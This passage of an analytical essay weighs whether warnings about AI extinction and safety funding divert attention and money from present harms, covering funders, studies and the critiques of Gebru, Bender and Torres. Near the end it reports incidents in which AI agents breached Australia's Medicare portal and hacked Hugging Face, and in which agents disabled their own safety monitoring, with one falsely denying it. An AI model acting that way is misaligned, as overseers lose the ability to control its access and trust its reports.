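That is a fair summary, but the control group read nothing. The experiments therefore tested whether reading about extinction displaces worries people already have. They did not test the effect of a newspaper printing a story about extinction instead of one about wrongful arrests, or of months of such coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulators' attention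 an open question.

### Before and after spring 2023

According to Häggström, Grunewald's 2023 comparison examined how several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics changed after GPT-4 and the two open letters put extinction in the news. Swoboda and colleagues report that search interest in AI ethics and related harms held steady or rose, and that ethics organisations continued to receive funding. Häggström thinks the results point quite clearly to a substantial net increase for AI ethics over the rest of that year.

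The increase could have many other causes, most obviously the technology itself. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and both probably raised interest in every question about AI. Ethics research might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so money awarded in 2023 may reflect what they thought in 2022.

Häggström also describes a 2023 experiment by Friedrich, in which people who had first encountered AI safety concerns showed more support for tackling problems in AI ethics. This result fits the idea of a growing pool, but it is again about the public. Neither Grunewald nor Hoes and Gilardi measured how funders or legislators choose between the two fields.

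Swoboda and colleagues give examples of what lawmakers have done. President Biden's executive order on AI addressed bias, fraud and job losses. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. They concede that Britain's AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk, but consider that natural for an international meeting. These examples make it hard to argue that extinction talk stops lawmakers from acting on present harms, though so few can't show how often it delays them. One member of the team, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a pause.

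### Investment and regulation

Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that extinction talk causes investment. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the increase in funding and the fear of extinction.

Critics still find the timing of such warnings suspicious. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion in 2026, seventeen days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the existential risks of AI. A funding round of that size probably took longer than seventeen days to arrange, but the essay could have helped, since a technology that might end civilisation also sounds valuable to investors.

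Both sides use the tobacco industry to argue about regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, describes cigarette executives meeting in 1953 and deciding to ask for more research rather than directly dispute the findings on smoking. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies have a new method, flooding the debate with possible future risks. Swoboda and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from tobacco. Industries facing regulation usually play down their dangers, they argue, and a company that tells legislators its product might kill everyone is inviting them to act. Lobbying records would be better evidence than either analogy. *Nature*'s editors would have a stronger case if those records showed that the firms warning of extinction also oppose audits and liability for today's products.

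### The money on each side

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the organisation's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The organisation expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture and a critic of the existential-risk movement, estimates that a small circle of donors has put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI, according to Fortune (2025). The donors include Dustin Moskovitz, whose family fortune has paid for most of Coefficient Giving's grants. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, cited Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

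That estimate dates from November 2025 or earlier, and spending has since exceeded it. Coefficient Giving's own figures for 2024 to 2026 total about $1.52 billion. Roughly two-thirds of that is the $1 billion for 2026, a year that had not begun when the estimate was made, and part of the 2026 figure is still a projection.

"Existential-risk funding" is also an imprecise label. Coefficient Giving reports more than $70 million in funding over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face over several days. That attack was a present harm by any ordinary definition, even if Redwood studies it partly as a warning of worse to come.

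Public-interest AI funding is smaller and harder to add up. The largest programme is Humanity AI, a $500 million commitment by ten American foundations. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) dates the commitment to 14 October 2025. The MacArthur Foundation says the money will come partly through a pooled fund and partly through each foundation's own grants. It calls these investments new but does not say how much the foundations were already spending.

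The pooled fund has so far announced a small part of the total. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $8 million for the first recipients, including $500,000 each for DAIR and the AI Now Institute. The other $10 million is for an open call, which Humanity AI (2026) launched in September for community-led projects in education, labour and the arts. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments for August 2026 equalled 70% of the total Humanity AI has promised for five years.

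Current AI, the second large programme, began at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Its *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) announced $400 million from the French government, foundations and companies including Google and Salesforce. The programme's three areas are accountability, wider access to data, and open-source tools, so much of the money may go to building AI rather than to accountability. Ford and MacArthur support both Current AI and Humanity AI, so adding the two totals could count some grants twice.

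Europe has a smaller programme aimed more directly at policy. The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* reports that the fund raised €10 million in eighteen months to support public-interest groups.

Some grants are hard to place on either side. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports $50 million in grants, including $40.5 million for 208 community organisations, and another $50 million committed for 2026. The money reaches local communities, but it comes from a foundation tied to an AI company, and the second wave of grants supports organisations that use AI.

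### What the totals can't show

The totals show that safety has a much richer main funder, but not that its money would otherwise have gone to ethics. Suppose ethics funding rises from $100 million to $150 million while safety funding triples. If ethics funding would have reached $200 million without the competition, safety has cost it $50 million. If it would have stayed at $100 million, the publicity about extinction may have helped it. The recorded sums are the same in both cases, so better evidence would be a foundation that cut its ethics grants or turned away ethics applicants to pay for safety research.

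Coefficient Giving's funding looks more like a growing pool than a fixed one. Its total giving rose by more than 50% in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, and Smith reports that it is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. AI safety now accounts for about half of that, but other causes have gained too. GiveWell, which directs donations to highly cost-effective programmes that save and improve lives, announces new support from Coefficient Giving in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

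Coefficient Giving also says staff time is the main limit on its work. If so, cancelling an AI safety grant wouldn't obviously free money for accountability. The causes it names as growing are global health, farm animal welfare and biosecurity.

Existential-risk research could instead draw people away from work on present harms. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries to compete for talent, and a computer scientist who joins a safety laboratory has less time to audit welfare software. Critics also argue that donors shape which questions researchers ask, which a comparison of funding totals would not show.

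The pool may soon grow much faster. Smith cites an estimate that the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give away roughly $40 billion annually. One percent of that annual giving would be $400 million, four times Humanity AI's yearly average. Whether accountability work gets that much depends on the new donors, many of whom will have made their money at AI companies.

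### The argument returns

In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation post brought the risk of human extinction from AI back into the news. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic among people who had just learned that leading AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX then called for slower development.

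In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) replied much as *Nature* had in 2023. Lennard argues that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms, and that the people who profit from AI will probably profit from investment in AI safety too. Lennard finds the timing suspicious because opposition to AI was growing across party lines, with campaigns against data centres and bans on AI in classrooms.

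Those examples also count against the claim that extinction talk crowds out present harms. The campaigns and bans gained ground after three years of repeated extinction warnings from prominent researchers and executives. They would support Lennard's argument better if they had faltered as the warnings grew louder.

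## Gebru, Bender and Torres on who funds existential-risk research

The critique of existential-risk funding began with a dispute inside Google. In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led the company's ethical AI team, and colleagues kept asking what they should consider when working with large language models. Gebru told the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure that she messaged Emily Bender to ask for a paper to send these colleagues. The two ended up writing one with several others, "Stochastic Parrots," which warned about the energy large models use, training data too big to check, and fluent text that readers mistake for understanding.

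MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that Google forced Gebru out on 2 December 2020 after a long disagreement over the paper's release. Google says she resigned, according to PBS's *Fmr. Google Insider on Whistleblowers, Unions and AI Bias*. A year later she founded DAIR to do AI research outside the big technology companies.

### The essay in Wired

Gebru set out her objection to the funding in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022). The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had just gone bankrupt, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

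1. Billionaires connected to effective altruism have spent heavily on preventing an AGI apocalypse.
2. Research priorities follow funding.
3. Some of the money goes to companies that try to build "beneficial" AGI, and each release pushes rivals to build larger models and drop safety features.
4. Those models already harm marginalised people, for instance by producing hateful text and disinformation on a large scale.

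Gebru concludes that the money hurts the people it is supposed to protect. Her counter-example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that built language technology to help revive te reo Māori. It licenses its data under the principle of *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, so that data taken from Māori benefits them first. Stability AI, by contrast, scraped artists' work without their consent.

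Te Hiku Media shows that a small organisation can build useful AI on its own terms, but not how much good another million dollars would do there or how such projects would restrain the large companies.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, where the essay doesn't distinguish grants from investments. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a sympathetic guide to Gebru's later work, says that $500 million of it came from FTX and a sister firm, Alameda Research. That was an investment, and without Anthropic the money would probably have gone into another company rather than Māori speech software. Gebru also mentions that FTX's charitable fund sponsored $100,000 in prizes for the best papers at a safety workshop. A donor could have spent that money on accountability instead.

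A commenter on a copy of the essay posted to an effective altruism site thought Gebru had made a good case about present harms but was wrong that investors' interests had captured safety research. The commenter suggested that effective altruists respond by working on the harms she listed.

### Forums, prizes and careers

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety field grows by looking at web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, and decides to work on AI risk. The student then takes a job building large language models and reads safety papers from the forums in the evenings.

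The job is the strongest support for Gebru's argument, because someone who wanted to make AI safer has ended up building it. FTX's fund strengthened many of the groups and media projects that spread these ideas, but the community kept going after the fund dissolved, so it didn't depend on one donor.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a warning about monoculture from this fieldwork: a close-knit group relies on trust and reputation and has outsized influence on policy. It proposes that safety researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can challenge their claims. That proposal would not change how funding is divided. Most young fields also recruit students and award prizes, and knowing how researchers came to a belief doesn't show whether it is right.

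### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL thesis, from their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, is that seven overlapping ideologies drive the race to AGI. They drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about money, and histories of eugenics, according to Jaiswal's 2025 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The landmarks in the table come from Globaia.

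| Ideology | Central idea | Landmark |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to transcend human limits | Julian Huxley's 1957 essay |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and order can expand without limit, helped by free markets | Extropy Institute, 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon surpass people | The word coined in 1991 |
| Cosmism | Humans merged with machines will spread through space and re-engineer it | Ben Goertzel's manifesto, 2010 |
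| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | LessWrong, 2009 |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation show how to do the most good | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority | Oxford philosophers, late 2010s |

The paper makes three claims that need separate evidence: a historical claim that these ideologies descend from eugenics, a causal claim that they drive the AGI race, and a moral claim that their followers neglect or demean people alive today.

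### Descent from eugenics

First-wave eugenicists, beginning with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, tried to improve the population by controlling who had children. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979. Second-wave eugenicists hoped to improve people within a single generation, using genetic engineering and other new technology. Huxley connects the two waves, since he promoted transhumanism in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959.

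That part of the history is solid, but the connection is weaker for the later movements in the acronym. Effective altruism began with global poverty, and its link to transhumanism comes largely from people who belong to both movements. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the label helps outsiders notice assumptions that quarrelling technologists share, much as Republicans and Democrats both take elections for granted. But Brennan says Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman.

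Even a complete history of the ideas behind existential-risk research would not settle whether AI could escape human control. Galton pioneered correlation and regression as well as eugenics, and researchers now use both statistical methods to look for racial bias in algorithms. The history of existential-risk research is a better reason to look for its blind spots than to reject its conclusions.

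Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Harms that affect society directly were mentioned in 11% of the safety papers, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

Some of that gap comes from the method. Each paper could have only one main class, and Silva defined ethics to include research on discrimination, so a paper on racial bias would usually count as ethics even if a safety researcher wrote it.

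Silva's evidence about companies is harder to dismiss. AI developers' frontier safety frameworks set out which dangerous capabilities would trigger extra safeguards. Most cover weapons, hacking and loss of control but have no trigger for discrimination. NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks are exceptions.

### Hope, fear and the race to AGI

In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru calls AGI utopia and AGI apocalypse "two sides of the same coin". She points to Elon Musk, whose fear of somebody else's AGI gave him a reason to build one. He grew alarmed when Google bought DeepMind and then helped to found OpenAI. In 2023 he signed the pause letter and afterwards announced another AI company, xAI. Gebru says the announcement came the next day, while Globaia puts it three months later.

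People on the safety side accept some of this. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that the "doomer" canon inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI. Safety research has also made AI easier to sell. In a 2017 paper, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI later used the method to build ChatGPT.

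Worry about AGI seems to have helped start the leading companies, but it probably explains much less of their growth. Coefficient Giving gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. By 2023 Microsoft's investment had reportedly reached $10 billion, and ChatGPT's success had given investors a commercial motive.

The thesis also groups together people who want opposite things. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres's view that effective altruists and accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, have "more or less identical" visions of the future. But Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of the campaign group PauseAI, has spoken at a Stop the AI Race protest. The investor Marc Andreessen, by contrast, thinks delay causes deaths. According to Brennan, Torres also supports a moratorium, perhaps a permanent one, which puts Torres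 closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen on the most important policy question.

These differences matter to donors because buying shares in an AGI company may well speed up the race, while a grant to people campaigning against AGI is unlikely to. Globaia's list of where the money went makes the distinction harder to see by putting a $5.16 million grant to the Center for AI Safety under "xAI" because the center's director advises xAI.

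### People alive now

Torres's moral criticism is mainly of longtermism. Torres cites an estimate that 10^58 people could exist in the future, compared with 1.3 billion now living in multidimensional poverty. If every life counts equally, raising the chance of that future by one in 10^48 is worth 10 billion lives in expectation, which outweighs anything a donor could do for the 1.3 billion. Torres was once a longtermist and left partly after reading about utopian movements that became violent. Torres argues that people who expect paradise can excuse almost any means of reaching it.

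Brennan replies that philosophers in these movements mostly treat such arguments as paradoxes to solve, and that large effective altruist funders split their money between helping present and future people. People who work on AI risk generally expect dangerous systems within decades. If AI might kill everyone in 30 years, trying to prevent that is justified without counting 10^58 future people, and a safety researcher can reject longtermism. Brennan therefore thinks the real dispute is about facts, mainly how dangerous AI is.

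Some prominent people do play down present harms. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, who was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that digital intelligence replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports one explanation from the ethics side for why members of an elite worry about extinction, which is that AI is unlikely to harm them unless it harms everyone else first. That may be true of some donors, and it is a good reason to give other people a say in how foundations spend money on AI, but it has no bearing on how likely extinction is.

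### Bender's argument about hype

Bender's main objection is about the technology itself rather than its builders' beliefs. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Alexander Koller imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. When the other asks for help fighting off a bear with some sticks, the octopus has no useful advice, because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks. Bender thinks language models have the same limitation. In an interview with The Markup, Gebru similarly compares language models to parrots and adds that calling the models intelligent lets companies "relinquish their responsibility to build safe systems".

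Bender and Alex Hanna apply this to the industry in *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that "AI" is a marketing term for a mix of technologies, and that those who promise utopia and those who predict doom both hype the same products. Their May 2026 podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, describes Senator Bernie Sanders's panel on AI's existential threat as another step in a "descent into doomerism".

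Bender and Torres have opponents in common, but they agree less than that suggests. If AGI is mostly a sales pitch, there is little reason to ban it permanently. Brennan points out that Torres has also written that a global catastrophe is almost certain if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate.

Later results in mathematics count against Bender's view. In 2022 Gebru could cite Galactica, a Meta model meant to solve maths problems. Meta took down the public demo after three days because it produced articles on subjects such as the benefits of eating crushed glass. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's model, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof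 is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Claude had no existing proof to repeat, though one can still argue that it doesn't understand prime numbers. The case for worrying about capable AI rests on what systems can do, whether or not they understand it. The octopus in Bender's thought experiment was harmless because it couldn't help someone facing a bear.

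A narrower version of the hype argument still holds, because a model that proves theorems could still give a patient dangerous advice. The proof checker Lean automatically rejects a wrong step, but nobody has an equivalent check for a medical question or an asylum interview. Gebru and Torres make the related engineering argument that nobody can design adequate safety tests for a system meant to do everything.

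### Faulty products or loss of control

Gebru put the argument in terms of liability in autumn 2026, after winning a Right Livelihood Award. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing faulty and unreliable systems. She accused them of lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. Goodman (2026) reports in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that President Trump and technology executives had signed voluntary safety standards two days before the interview. That fits Gebru's complaint about self-regulation, though signing voluntary standards doesn't remove anyone's liability.

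OpenAI's disclosures suggest that a system can be both faulty and powerful. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), although the prime minister called the direct effects minor.

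ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

The Medicare breach was a present harm, and the delay in reporting it was a failure of accountability. The breach was also a small loss of control, since an agent entered a system it should not have entered. The monitoring cases look more like an early warning, because a company would use monitoring to notice something worse. David Krueger told Democracy Now! that models breaking into other systems is "what we should expect" given how little developers understand them. Someone who shares Gebru's view could reply that a company released a defective product.

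Those two accounts differ over what would fix the problem. If tighter permissions and ordinary security testing end such incidents, "defective product" will have been an adequate description. If more capable agents keep finding ways around the controls, Krueger's explanation will look better. Nineteen cases that OpenAI chose to publish are not enough evidence to tell which account is right.

A legal duty to report breaches could have alerted Australia in June, whichever explanation is right. People who work on accountability also comment on such incidents. When PBS's *Amanpour and Company* (2026) covered the earlier Hugging Face hack, it interviewed Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute.

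### What they would pay for

Gebru and Torres want researchers to stop trying to build AGI and instead build well-scoped systems, such as a tool that detects one crop disease or translates one language. They give the example of Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages. It lost potential investors who believed that OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although large models do poorly in those languages. The example shows hype diverting private investment, but it isn't evidence that anyone lost a grant to existential-risk research.

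When an audience member at the Truthdig event asked what policies to support, Gebru began with the workers who label data and the people whose data companies take. She also mentioned synthetic text polluting the information people rely on, AI used against refugees at borders, and false arrests based on face recognition. Bender and Hanna put more weight on disclosure rules, workers' bargaining power and refusing to use the products. Torres would slow or halt new technology much more broadly. Brennan considers this reckless because so many people depend on medical and economic progress.

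Of the three, Gebru comes closest to explicitly asking funders to redirect money. She complains that longtermism never tells billionaires to "give away their resources right now for people who exist right now". That demand covers their whole fortunes, of which safety grants are a small part, and in her Wired essay she doesn't name any grant that a foundation should cancel. A donor persuaded by all three critics would know to stop backing AGI companies, but would still have to choose between, say, a Māori speech project and a union for data workers, and decide whether either should replace research on controlling agents.

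Another option is to enforce existing law, as states have begun to do against OpenAI. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

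The suits support Gebru's view that governments can act on today's harms without waiting for a new law on superintelligence. They fit less well with her claim that grand marketing protects the firms. The states allege that OpenAI made its product sound too safe, and an executive who has publicly warned about AI's dangers may find it harder to argue in court that nobody foresaw them.

Donors could help such cases by paying for audits, expert witnesses or legal aid for families. If the states win, damages and court orders would give every AI company a reason to test its products more carefully. Liability is less effective against the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns and nobody could sue after human extinction.
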